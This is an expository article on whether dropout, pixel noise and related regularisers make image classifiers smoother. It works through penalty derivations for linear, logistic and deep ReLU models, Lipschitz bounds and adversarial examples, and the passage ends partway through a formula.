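# Dropout and related regularisers: their effect on the smoothness of image classifiers

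## What dropout, smoothness and adversarial examples are

Dropout is a technique for training neural networks that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012 to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to learn the noise in its training data along with the patterns. It is also reputed to make the learned function smoother, so that a small change to an image changes the output less. Two further claims build on that reputation: smoother classifiers do better on new images, and smoothness protects a classifier against images deliberately altered to cause a mistake.

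An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a list of logits, one score per class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit, and the margin is the difference between that logit and the next highest. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) builds this function entirely from units, also called neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training images.

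A network with millions of weights can reach a very low loss by fitting quirks that exist only in the training set. The usual measure of this is the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on unseen test images. A classifier with 99% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy has a gap of 9 points. The gap should be read alongside test accuracy, since a classifier that guesses at random has a gap of about zero. A regulariser is any change to training intended to improve results on unseen images. Weight decay, for example, adds a penalty on large weights to the loss.

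### The dropout algorithm

The user picks a dropout rate p, the probability that a unit is set to zero, and the layers to which dropout applies. Training then runs as follows for each image:

1. Compute the outputs of the layer's units as usual.
2. Draw a random mask with one entry per unit, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.
3. Multiply each output by its mask entry, and multiply the outputs that survive by 1/(1-p).
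4. Pass the result to the next layer, compute the loss, and work out the weight update through the surviving units only.
5. Draw a new mask for the next image.

At test time the mask and the rescaling are off, and the full network classifies the image. The factor 1/(1-p) keeps the average signal the same during training as at test time. If a unit's output is 3 and p is 0.5, the next layer receives 6 half the time and 0 the other half during training, which averages to 3.

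*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest early account. It shrinks the weights at test time instead of rescaling the outputs during training, and notes that the two versions are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted. Its p is the probability of *keeping* a unit, so the rates given here are one minus that p. Software now rescales during training. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says every framework's dropout layer works this way, and warns that units will keep dropping out at random if the user forgets to switch the network to evaluation mode. Some methods do this deliberately (test-time dropout), which makes the classifier's output random. In ordinary use, no units are dropped when the trained network classifies a new image, so dropout can change the classifier's smoothness only through the weights learned in training.

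Dropout was originally meant to reduce overfitting, not to make classifiers smoother. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) attributed overfitting to units that are useful only in combination with several specific other units. If half the units are removed at random on each training image, no unit can rely on specific others, and each has to detect something useful in many different contexts. Srivastava and colleagues also interpreted dropout as a form of model averaging. A network with n units contains 2^n possible "thinned" networks, one for each mask, all sharing the same weights, and the full network at test time approximates the average of their predictions. When they tested this approximation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they had to average over about 50 random masks to match the full network's error, and using more masks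 reduced the error only slightly.

Their direct evidence on co-adaptation is more limited. They trained two small networks of 256 hidden units to reconstruct digits, one with dropout and one without. The units of the dropout network seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while those of the other network looked meaningless individually. The average activation was also lower with dropout, at about 0.7 compared with about 2.0 without it. These observations of hidden units, made mostly by eye, don't show how strongly the output reacts to the pixels. The link to smoothness came from mathematical work on the penalty that dropout implicitly applies.

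Dropout's gains in accuracy were large for their time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Srivastava and colleagues reported a test error of 12.61% with dropout in every layer, against 14.98% for the best convolutional network without dropout in their comparison. (A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image.) On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error fell from 43.48% to 37.20%. The benefit depended on the amount of training data. On MNIST, dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 training images, helped more as the set grew, and then helped less once overfitting was no longer much of a problem.

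These networks were trained with both dropout and a cap on the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. In a comparison on MNIST, the error was 1.62% with weight decay alone, 1.35% with the cap alone, 1.25% with dropout and weight decay, and 1.05% with dropout and the cap. Because a cap on weights limits how much a layer can amplify a change in its input, the cap and similar regularisers have to be kept fixed when testing whether dropout makes the function smoother.

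Current image classifiers use dropout less uniformly than stochastic depth, a related method that skips whole blocks of layers at random during training and is also known as drop path or layer dropout. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) lists the training settings of six well-known convolutional networks, all older than the paper. Three used dropout at a rate of 0.2, while all six used stochastic depth, at rates from 0.05 to 0.2. Among newer models, *SF-Mamba* (2026) uses stochastic depth as part of its standard regularisation on ImageNet, a benchmark of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Practice varies more among vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses drop-path rates of 0.3 to 0.4 for models of 303 million to 6.7 billion parameters,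 whereas *Growing to See* (2026) sets the rate to zero when it trains a network to fill in hidden patches. The appropriate rate also depends on the size of the dataset. According to *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026), ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, needs much lower rates on the larger version of ImageNet than on the standard one.

### Smoothness and two ways to measure it

"Smooth" here means that the logits change little when the pixels change little. For a single image, the input Jacobian is a matrix with one row per logit and one column per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that pixel value. The spectral norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so a tiny change to the image moves the logits by at most the size of the change times the spectral norm.

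The Lipschitz constant extends this from one image to all of them. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard definition: a function f is K-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs u and v, the distance between f(u) and f(v) is at most K times the distance between u and v. The smallest such K is the (global) Lipschitz constant. Restricting u and v to inputs within a small distance of one image gives a local Lipschitz constant. A classifier can be steady around real images and still have a large global constant, because of a region of pixel space that contains no photographs.

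Mathematicians usually use "smooth" differently, to mean that a function has derivatives, often of every order. A ReLU network is not smooth in this sense, because its graph has kinks where units switch on and off, but its Lipschitz constant is finite. The kinks cause little trouble in practice, since the network's Jacobian is defined at almost every input. The function sin(1000x) has derivatives of every order, even though its slope reaches 1000.

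Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, and no known method stays feasible as networks grow, so researchers compute lower and upper bounds instead. The lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a sample of images. The true constant is the largest such norm over all inputs, so the sample's maximum cannot exceed it. The upper bound is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. It holds because the Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their individual constants, and ReLU has constant 1.

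A network with two pixels, two hidden ReLU units and two logits shows both. Let x₁ and x₂ be the pixel values, centred so that they can be negative. The first weight matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the second has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), and there are no bias terms. The first logit is then ReLU(2x₁) and the second is 3·ReLU(x₂).

- At the image (1, -1) the second hidden unit is off. The Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and its spectral norm is 2.
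- At the image (1, 1) both units are on. The Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and its spectral norm is 3.
- The spectral norms of the two weight matrices are 2 and 3, so the upper bound is 6.

Checking the four on-off patterns of the hidden units shows that the true constant is 3. A sample containing only the image (1, -1) gives a lower bound of 2, and adding (1, 1) raises it to 3. The upper bound is 6, twice the true constant, because the first layer stretches most along the first coordinate and the second layer along the other, so no single change to the image is stretched the most by both. Swapping the 1 and the 3 in the second matrix leaves the upper bound at 6, but both layers then stretch most along the first coordinate, and the true constant doubles to 6. Two networks can therefore have the same product of spectral norms and quite different sensitivity.

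In deep networks the upper bound becomes extremely loose. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, first trained a small classifier on points in a plane, where they could sample a million inputs and get close to the true Lipschitz constant. The lower bound was 135.8, the dense estimate 144.2 and the upper bound 389.1. For ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. To check whether the lower bound was also badly off, they took the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms for the smaller ResNet18 and blended them into new inputs. This raised the norms by less than a factor of two, which is decent evidence that the lower bound reflects how the network behaves near real images, although it could still miss a steep spot between the sampled points. Khromov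 and Singh estimate that computing the lower bound on all of ImageNet takes nearly as much computation as a full training run.

Neither number means much without the margin. Multiplying the small network's second weight matrix by ten makes the Jacobians, both bounds, the true constant and every margin ten times larger. The network then looks ten times less smooth, but every image keeps its predicted class. The ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant governs those decisions, and it is also the basis of one kind of certified radius, a distance within which a proof rules out any change of class.

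### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong class, they searched for the smallest change r such that the classifier assigns x + r to that class and all pixel values stay within the valid range. An approximate search succeeded on every image and every network they tried, including the convolutional network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The changes were hard or impossible to see, and many of the altered images also fooled networks with different architectures or training data.

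"Smallest" requires a measure of size, and two are in common use. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical L-infinity limit is 8/255, which lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by this much gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Results under one norm do not carry over directly to the other.

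Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack. For one of their digit classifiers, with a test error of 1.64%, Szegedy and colleagues found changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The Jacobian explains most of this difference. Over a small distance, a logit is almost a linear function of the pixels, and a random change lies mostly outside the one direction that affects it. With n pixels, the typical effect of a random change is smaller than the worst-case effect of a change of the same size by a factor of √n, which is 28 for a digit image of 784 pixels. This difference matters for dropout because its noise is also random, and is applied to units rather than to the pixels an attacker changes.

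The standard attack today is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image itself or at a random point within the permitted distance, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Under an L-infinity limit, the step usually changes every pixel value by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the result lies outside the permitted distance or the valid pixel range, the attack moves it to the nearest permitted point, which is the "projection" in the name. It then repeats the process, often for tens of steps and from several random starting points.

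Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a specified attack of a given size. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 test images, and PGD finds a successful change within 8/255 for 50 of those. Its robust accuracy is then 40%. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 40 images. A network that scores well under a weak attack can score near zero under a strong one.

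Adversarial training uses the attack as a regulariser. Each training step runs the attack against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images, either alone or together with the originals. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to each update, which makes the method slow. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form that kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of it. Their small digit network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for a network of that size with carefully applied dropout and 1.6% with weight decay alone. These error rates are for unaltered test images and do not measure how the networks perform under attack.

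The case for dropout as a smoother depends on three questions. Is a classifier trained with dropout less sensitive to its pixels, once dropout is turned off, than the same classifier trained without it? Are classifiers that are smoother relative to their margins more accurate on new images? If dropout does smooth a classifier, does it do so in the worst direction as well as in random ones, and so raise robust accuracy under a strong attack?

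## Derivations: what dropout penalises

The training loss averaged over all possible dropout masks equals the ordinary loss plus an extra term, the dropout penalty. Training with dropout tends to move away from weights for which this penalty is large. If the penalty were always large for steep functions and small for gentle ones, mathematics alone would show that dropout makes functions smoother. This condition nearly holds for linear regression, but it holds less well with each step towards a deep image classifier.

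### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y from features x₁, x₂, … as the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and its loss is the squared error (y − w·x)². The gradient of the prediction with respect to the features is the weight vector w, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of w. Dropout on the features sets each xⱼ to 0 with probability p and to xⱼ/(1 − p) otherwise.

1. The rescaling keeps the noisy feature's average at xⱼ, so the average prediction is still w·x.
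2. The square of the noisy feature averages (1-p) · xⱼ²/(1-p)² = xⱼ²/(1-p). Subtracting xⱼ² gives the feature's variance, xⱼ² · p/(1-p).
3. The mask entries are independent, so the variance of the prediction is the sum of the separate variances, each multiplied by wⱼ².
4. The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance.

Together these steps give

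expected dropout loss = (y − w·x)² + p/(1-p) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

The formula is exact. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) derived it in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* as a special case of a result for generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. They use half the squared error, so their penalty carries a factor of ½. Over a whole training set, the penalty on each weight is proportional to the sum of its feature's squared values. Dropout in linear regression is therefore the same as weight decay after rescaling every feature to the same overall size.

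Take an image with features (1, 1) and p = 0.5, so that p/(1-p) = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both predict 2, but the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first and 4 for the second. Averaging over the four dropout masks gives the same values. With weights (1, 1) the noisy predictions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and their average squared distance from 2 is 2. With weights (2, 0) they are 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the average is 4. Dropout favours the weights that spread the prediction over both features, and those weights also have the smaller gradient norm, √2 ≈ 1.41 compared with 2.

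Dropout also shrinks the weights. If the target is 2, the expected loss is lowest at weights (2/3, 2/3), where the prediction is only 1.33 and the gradient norm is 0.94. This uniform shrinking does not make a decision more stable, because the prediction divided by the gradient norm is 1.41 for both (1, 1) and (2/3, 2/3). The ratio is only 1 for (2, 0), so the useful smoothing in this example comes entirely from spreading the weight across both inputs.

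### Features that are zero on every training image

The penalty multiplies each squared weight by the squared feature, so a feature that is zero on all training images adds nothing to it. The corner pixels of handwritten digits are close to this case, since they are almost always black. If the example had a third feature that was 0 throughout training, the weights (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1000) would have the same ordinary loss and the same dropout penalty, although their slopes are 1.41 and about 1,000. Gradient descent would leave the third weight at its random starting value, with or without dropout, because the update to that weight is proportional to the feature, which is zero. Weight decay would shrink the weight towards zero. An attacker can brighten a corner pixel, and without weight decay the slope in that direction depends on the random starting weight.

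Features with small values cause a milder version of the same problem. Dropout applies the same penalty to a weight of 100 on a feature that always equals 0.01 as to a weight of 1 on a feature that always equals 1.

Dropout constrains some directions in which the training data never vary. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image. The ordinary loss depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂, so the weights (1, 1) and (101, -99) fit equally well. Dropout sometimes removes one pixel and keeps the other, which gives the second pair a penalty about 10,000 times larger. In linear regression, dropout therefore leaves the slope unconstrained only along pixels that are zero in every training image.

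### Logistic regression

For two classes, logistic regression computes a score z = w·x and converts it to a probability μ = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) for the first class. The loss is ln(1 + e^z) − yz, where y is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second. Dropout noise averages out of the second term, which is linear in z. The first term is convex, so noise raises its average. This increase is the dropout penalty, which does not depend on the labels.

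There is no simple closed form for this penalty. Wager and colleagues approximate it by half the curvature of the first term times the variance of the noisy score. The curvature is μ(1−μ), which gives, for one image,

penalty ≈ ½ · p/(1-p) · μ(1−μ) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ²

The new factor μ(1−μ) is 0.25 at a predicted probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99. It shrinks exponentially as the score grows, while the squared weights grow only quadratically, so large enough weights bring the approximate penalty close to zero. Making a classifier steeper can therefore reduce this penalty.

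Helmbold and Long (2014) show in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* that the fading is partly an artefact of the approximation. Dropout noise can be large, which makes the curvature at the clean score a poor guide to the loss at the noisy scores. The table compares the two penalties for a single feature equal to 1 and p = 0.5; in this case the weight is also the slope.

| Weight | Predicted probability | Approximate penalty | Exact penalty |
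|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.002 | 0.35 |

The exact penalty levels off instead of fading. Helmbold and Long prove that with a single non-zero weight it stays below ln 2, about 0.69, however large the weight becomes. This does not cap the slope, because beyond a certain point a steeper classifier adds almost nothing to the penalty, and the ordinary loss keeps falling if the feature always points to the right class. They also prove that dropout training has a unique best set of weights only if every feature points to the right class in some examples and the wrong class in others. A pixel that is black in every image of one class and lit in some images of the other fails this condition. Raising its weight always lowers the expected dropout loss, so the optimal slope is infinite.

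Scaling up two or more non-zero weights together usually makes the exact penalty grow without bound, but this depends on the signs of the noisy scores. Take features (1, 1), p = 0.5 and weights (2c, -c). The clean score is c, but removing the first feature changes it to -2c and flips the decision, and for large c the penalty grows like c/2. With weights (c, c), no mask can flip the decision, and the penalty never exceeds about 0.17. Dropout thus puts strong pressure on classifiers whose features push the score in opposite directions, but little on classifiers that are steep because all their features push it the same way.

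Helmbold and Long describe the result as a preference for classifiers that put a very large weight on a single feature. But when the two features agree, spreading the weight still gives a lower penalty, as in linear regression. The penalty tends to 0.17 for (c, c) and to 0.35 for (2c, 0), so the gap no longer widens as the weights grow.

The term that leaves some slopes free also contributes to dropout's accuracy. A feature that is usually zero but very informative when present can have a large weight with little penalty, because the penalty ignores the examples where it is absent. Wager and colleagues simulated this with 50 useful features, each present 4% of the time, among 1,000 noise features. With 75 training examples, logistic regression reached 73% accuracy with dropout and 66% with weight decay on test cases that contained a useful feature. Over all test cases, accuracy was 55% with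 dropout and 53% with weight decay. Here dropout did better because it allowed some large weights, which does not fit well with the idea that it helps by making everything smoother.

### Deep networks: an explicit and an implicit effect

The linear result carries over to a network with dropout only on its last hidden layer. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, prove that with squared loss and a single output, the expected dropout loss is again the ordinary loss plus p/(1-p) times a sum of squares. (They too use half the squared error, which halves the penalty.) Each term is the square of the product of a hidden unit's output and its outgoing weight. The hidden units replace the features of the linear model, and training can change them.

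*The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separates two effects of dropout in any layer of a network trained with a classification loss. The explicit effect is the penalty, which is the average loss over all masks minus the loss without a mask. The implicit effect comes from the noise added to every update by using a single mask per image instead of that average.

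They approximate the explicit effect much as Wager and colleagues did. Let hⱼ be the output of hidden unit j and gⱼ the list of rates at which the logits change with hⱼ. The penalty for one image is roughly

½ · p/(1-p) · Σⱼ hⱼ² · (gⱼᵀ H gⱼ)

The diagonal entries of the matrix H have the form π(1−π), where π is the predicted probability of one class, so changes in a class's logit count most when its probability is near 1/2. With two classes and no hidden layer, the formula reduces to the logistic penalty. If dropout is applied in several layers, the penalties of the layers are summed.

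This is the strongest mathematical support for the claim that dropout smooths a deep network. The penalty is large when the logits react strongly to an active hidden unit, so dropout pushes the network towards stability around the training images. As in logistic regression, however, the weight on that stability falls as the network becomes confident. The derivation also treats removing a unit as a small disturbance, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it is often not small. They argue that expanding around the next layer instead can avoid the problem without changing the result.

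Their experiments used only text. They trained networks to predict the next word in Penn Treebank (about 0.9 million tokens), WikiText-2 (2.1 million) and WikiText-103 (103 million), and measured perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. To isolate the implicit effect, they averaged the loss over k masks before each update. This leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise in the updates by k. On the two smaller datasets, perplexity on held-out text got worse as k rose. Adding artificial noise of the right size to the updates restored it, so dropout's benefit there came partly from the noise itself.

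They then removed dropout and trained with their formulas instead. On Penn Treebank, the best perplexity was 112.0 with weight decay, 84.5 with the explicit penalty, 73.8 with ordinary dropout, and 73.0 with the explicit penalty plus noise designed to imitate the implicit effect. This is good evidence that the approximation captures what dropout does in those networks. On the same dataset, replacing H with a matrix that weights all outputs equally, which is closer to plain smoothness, lowered perplexity only to 108.8 even after thorough tuning, little better than weight decay.

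The implicit effect disappeared on the full WikiText-103. A transformer reached a perplexity of 23.4 with one mask per update and 23.1 with four, compared with 29.5 without regularisation and 24.1 with the explicit penalty. With a fifth of the data, one mask was again better than four, at 46.1 and 47.4. The balance between the two effects may differ in an image classifier, because a language model's vocabulary has thousands of entries and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. It is also unclear how the implicit effect changes smoothness. Wei and colleagues suggest that the noise favours networks whose loss is stable around the training data, but they base this on heuristic arguments from earlier work and do not give a precise account.

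### From hidden units to pixels

The chain rule connects sensitivity to hidden units with sensitivity to pixels. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) gives the formula for a ReLU network: the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels is the gradient with respect to the first layer's biases, multiplied by the first layer's weight matrix. The gradient with respect to the biases measures how strongly the output reacts to the summed input of each first-layer unit. An output that reacts weakly to the hidden units therefore reacts weakly to the pixels only if the first weight matrix does not amplify pixel changes much.

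The dropout penalty does contain some information about the first layer, since it includes the size of each hidden output hⱼ. But a hidden output can be small because large weights cancel. Consider two pixels that both equal 1 in the training data and a network with one hidden unit,

output = ReLU((K + 1)x₁ − Kx₂)

The hidden output on the training data is 1 for every K. If the target is also 1 and dropout with p = 0.5 is applied to the hidden unit, the ordinary loss is 0 and the penalty is 1, whatever the value of K. The slope with respect to the pixels, however, is 1 when K = 0 and about 142 when K = 100. This kind of cancellation may be realistic, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly equal. Because the penalty doesn't depend on K, it pushes training neither towards a large K nor away from one.

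Applying dropout to the pixels as well would break the cancellation. If dropout zeroes the second pixel but keeps and doubles the first, the network with K = 100 outputs 202 instead of 1. With dropout on the pixels alone, the expected loss is about 10,100 for that network and 1 for the network with K = 0. The effect of dropout on smoothness with respect to pixels therefore depends heavily on which layers have it, and a comparison of networks "with and without dropout" needs to state which layers those are.

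Loukas and colleagues prove an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network trained with a variant of dropout that computes the full network's outputs first and then switches off each unit with probability ½. The bound grows with how fast the first layer's biases still change late in training, and only logarithmically with the number of units, which makes it far tighter than a product of spectral norms can be. But it holds only under demanding conditions. Every pathway through the network must be active for some training image, and the spectral norm of the first weight matrix must stay below a fixed limit. The theorem has to assume this limit because the explicit penalty does not constrain that norm. The theorem also assumes steady training, so it does not establish that dropout makes a network smoother than it would be without dropout.

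### Aligned neurons and flat minima

Zhang and Xu follow the penalty on the last hidden layer further and find two consequences, which they call condensation and flatness. (Their title calls this penalty implicit, whereas Wei and colleagues would call it explicit.)

Condensation means that the incoming weight vectors of different units come to point in the same few directions. An example with two ReLU units and two training images shows why. Each unit's contributions to the output form a pair of numbers, one per image. The two pairs must add up to the target pair, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of their squared lengths. If one pair has a component perpendicular to the target, the other must cancel it, and both components add to the penalty. The penalty is therefore smallest when both pairs are parallel to the target, and the units then respond to the same pattern. This is the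 same spreading as in linear regression, except that the units also become copies of one another.

For data with a single input variable, Zhang and Xu prove a more general version. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, plus a straight-line term, fits the data exactly but switches between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than the data require. Then an arbitrarily small change to its weights can lower the penalty while keeping the fit. In their experiments with 1,000 hidden units, the fitted curve oscillated much more between the data points without dropout than with it, and the random choice of training examples did not produce condensation by itself. Of the derivations, this one comes closest to showing that dropout makes a function visibly smoother. However, the theorem limits the number of bends in one dimension, and a curve with few bends can still be steep.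 On CIFAR-10, the units of a ResNet-18 trained with dropout also pointed in fewer distinct directions, which shows that condensation occurs in image networks but provides little evidence about their slope.

A minimum is flat if the loss rises only slowly when the weights move away from it. Zhang and Xu measure this by the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer that already fits its training data, they prove that the dropout penalty reduces this sum as training continues, unless the penalty is already stationary there. In their experiments, dropout also gave flatter minima and better test accuracy. Accuracy was 98.7% with dropout and 98.1% without on MNIST, 60.6% and 59.2% for a convolutional network trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, and 54.7% and 34.1% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR accuracies are very low for those datasets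 because the networks trained on few images or computed each update from the full training set, so the sizes of the gains don't show how much dropout would help in ordinary practice.

Flatness concerns changes to weights, and Loukas and colleagues distinguish it from sensitivity to inputs. In the cancelling network above, the derivative of the output with respect to every weight is 1 on the training data, whether K is 0 or 100. The two versions are therefore equally flat by Zhang and Xu's measure, but one is 142 times steeper in the pixels than the other. Zhang and Xu's plots of the loss use random steps scaled to the size of each layer's weights. These steps would give different results for the two versions, so the plots provide somewhat more information about sensitivity to the pixels than the theorem does.

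A related description of dropout, also in terms of sensitivity to weights, uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the training labels responds to each weight. Wager and colleagues show that dropout in generalised linear models approximates weight decay after rescaling by the Fisher information, and *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) argues that dropout is essentially a regulariser that depends on it.

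### Rescaling, depth and negative penalties

The approximations above all make dropout look like adaptive weight decay. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, analyse fully connected ReLU networks without approximation, using squared loss and dropout in every layer except the output. They find several differences between dropout and weight decay, some of which favour dropout as a smoother.

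If one layer's weights are multiplied by 10 and the next layer's are divided by 10, a ReLU network without biases still computes the same function. (Any biases need a matching adjustment.) The dropout penalty also stays the same, but the weight-decay penalty changes. For example, in a network with one pixel, one hidden unit and one output, changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to 100.01. A network's slope depends only on the function it computes, so dropout has an advantage over weight decay in this respect.

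Depth points in the same direction. Take a network with four inputs, four units in every hidden layer and all weights equal to 0.5, and feed it the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Each extra layer doubles both its output and its slope. Their formula for the variance under dropout, at p = 0.5, gives:

| Layers | Output | Slope | Sum of squared weights | Dropout penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 61 |
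| 6 | 64 | 32 | 21 | 11,529 |

In this family, the dropout penalty grows exponentially with depth, while the weight-decay penalty grows only linearly. Dropout therefore penalises networks much more heavily than weight decay does when they build up a steep slope through many layers that each contribute modestly.

Helmbold and Long prove that multiplying any input feature by a constant does not change how well dropout training can fit the data, because the first layer's weights can compensate without changing the loss. For example, dividing every pixel value by 255 and multiplying the first-layer weights by 255 leaves the predictions and the dropout loss the same, but makes the slope per unit of pixel value 255 times greater. Dropout therefore cannot enforce any fixed limit on the Lipschitz constant. It can at most affect the slope relative to the scale of the training images.

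The penalty can even be negative in deep networks. Helmbold and Long give an example with two inputs, two hidden units and all weights equal to 1. For the input (1, -1) and the target 8, the full network outputs 0 and has a squared error of 64. Some dropout masks remove the negative input, which raises the output to 4 or 8, and the average error over all masks is 54. The variation caused by dropout therefore improves the fit on average, and the penalty is 54 - 64 = -10. Unlike the penalty in logistic regression, this penalty also depends on the label. Because it can be negative and depends on the label, it cannot be a measure of steepness in general.

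Another of Helmbold and Long's constructions is stronger evidence against the smoothness claim. The training data contain K inputs that are either all 0, with target 0, or all 1, with target 1. Averaging the inputs is the obvious smooth solution, but the average fluctuates when dropout removes some of them. They instead build a hidden layer in which each unit uses negative weights to respond only if its input is the first one that dropout keeps. The layer's total is then the same for every mask that leaves at least one input. They prove that for K above 18 and wide enough layers, this network has a lower expected dropout loss than any network without negative weights, including the one that averages.

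The network that is more stable under dropout is also steeper. Close to the all-ones input, its output is proportional to the larger of the first two inputs, so changing a single input can change the output by the same percentage. Relative to the size of the output, its slope is √K times that of the average, or 28 times for the 784 pixels of a digit image. In this case, dropout training favours robustness to deleted inputs at the expense of a small gradient. Helmbold and Long claim that every optimum uses negative weights, but not that this network is the optimum.

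They argue that such negative weights are a form of co-adaptation, the dependence between units that dropout was meant to prevent. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, arguing that dropout does prevent co-adaptation. The disagreement matters less for smoothness, because the construction has the same slope whether or not its weights count as co-adaptation.

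### What the derivations assume

The exact results cover linear models, squared loss with dropout on the last hidden layer, and specially constructed deep networks. The formula for general classifiers assumes that removing a unit has a small effect. Nearly all the arguments also concern the loss averaged over masks and assume that training gets close to its minimum, whereas real training uses one random mask at a time for a limited number of steps. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) notes that researchers have studied dropout and stochastic gradient descent extensively on their own, but that little theory exists for the two combined. The formulas also assume an independent mask entry for every unit, so they do not describe stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks.

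Within these limits, dropout discourages outputs that change a lot when active units are removed. How much this reduces the slope with respect to the pixels depends on the first layer's weights, the scale of the images and how confident the network becomes. The dropout penalty does not determine any of these. Weight decay and noise added to the pixels act on some of them more directly.

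## Derivations: how other regularisers act on smoothness

A training technique can limit a classifier's slope at the training images only or at every possible input, and it can limit the average slope or the maximum. Suppose the slope of a logit is 1 at 999 training images and 100 at one more. The average slope is then 1.1, the average squared slope is 11 and the maximum is 100. A penalty on the average does little to reduce the slope at the steepest image, which is the easiest one to attack. Dropout's penalty and most of the penalties below are averages over the training images.

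### Noise on the pixels

Adding noise to the training images is older than dropout, and its effect on smoothness is easier to derive. Take a network with one output f(x), trained with squared error, and add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ to every pixel. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the pixels, and let T be the sum of the second derivatives of f, one for each pixel.

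1. To first order, a noise vector ε changes the output by g·ε. This averages to zero, and its square averages to σ²‖g‖².
2. To second order, the curvature of f shifts the average output by ½σ²T, which changes the squared error by −σ²(y − f(x))T.

Together these give

expected noisy loss ≈ (y − f(x))² + σ²‖g‖² − σ²(y − f(x))T

The last term has no lower limit, so minimising this formula directly can go wrong. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that for training purposes the penalty reduces to one that contains only first derivatives and is never negative. A network that fits well predicts the average target for each input, so the errors y − f(x) average to about zero and the last term drops out. This leaves σ²‖g‖², the squared input gradient averaged over the training images. Tikhonov regularisation is the general name for squared penalties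 like this one. In linear regression the formula is exact and the noise is equivalent to ordinary weight decay.

The penalty from Gaussian pixel noise grows with the weights in two cases where the dropout penalty does not. Dropout noise is proportional to the value it disturbs, so it puts no penalty on the weight of a pixel that is always black. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation σ at every pixel, so with σ = 0.01, a weight of 1,000 on such a pixel adds a penalty of 100. The second case is the network ReLU((K + 1)x₁ − Kx₂), whose penalty under dropout on the hidden unit was the same for every K. With σ = 0.001 and both pixels equal to 1, the noise penalty is 0.000001 for K = 0 and 0.02 for K = 100, about 20,000 times larger.

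For a classification loss, the same expansion gives a penalty of roughly

½ · σ² · Σᵢ aᵢᵀ H aᵢ

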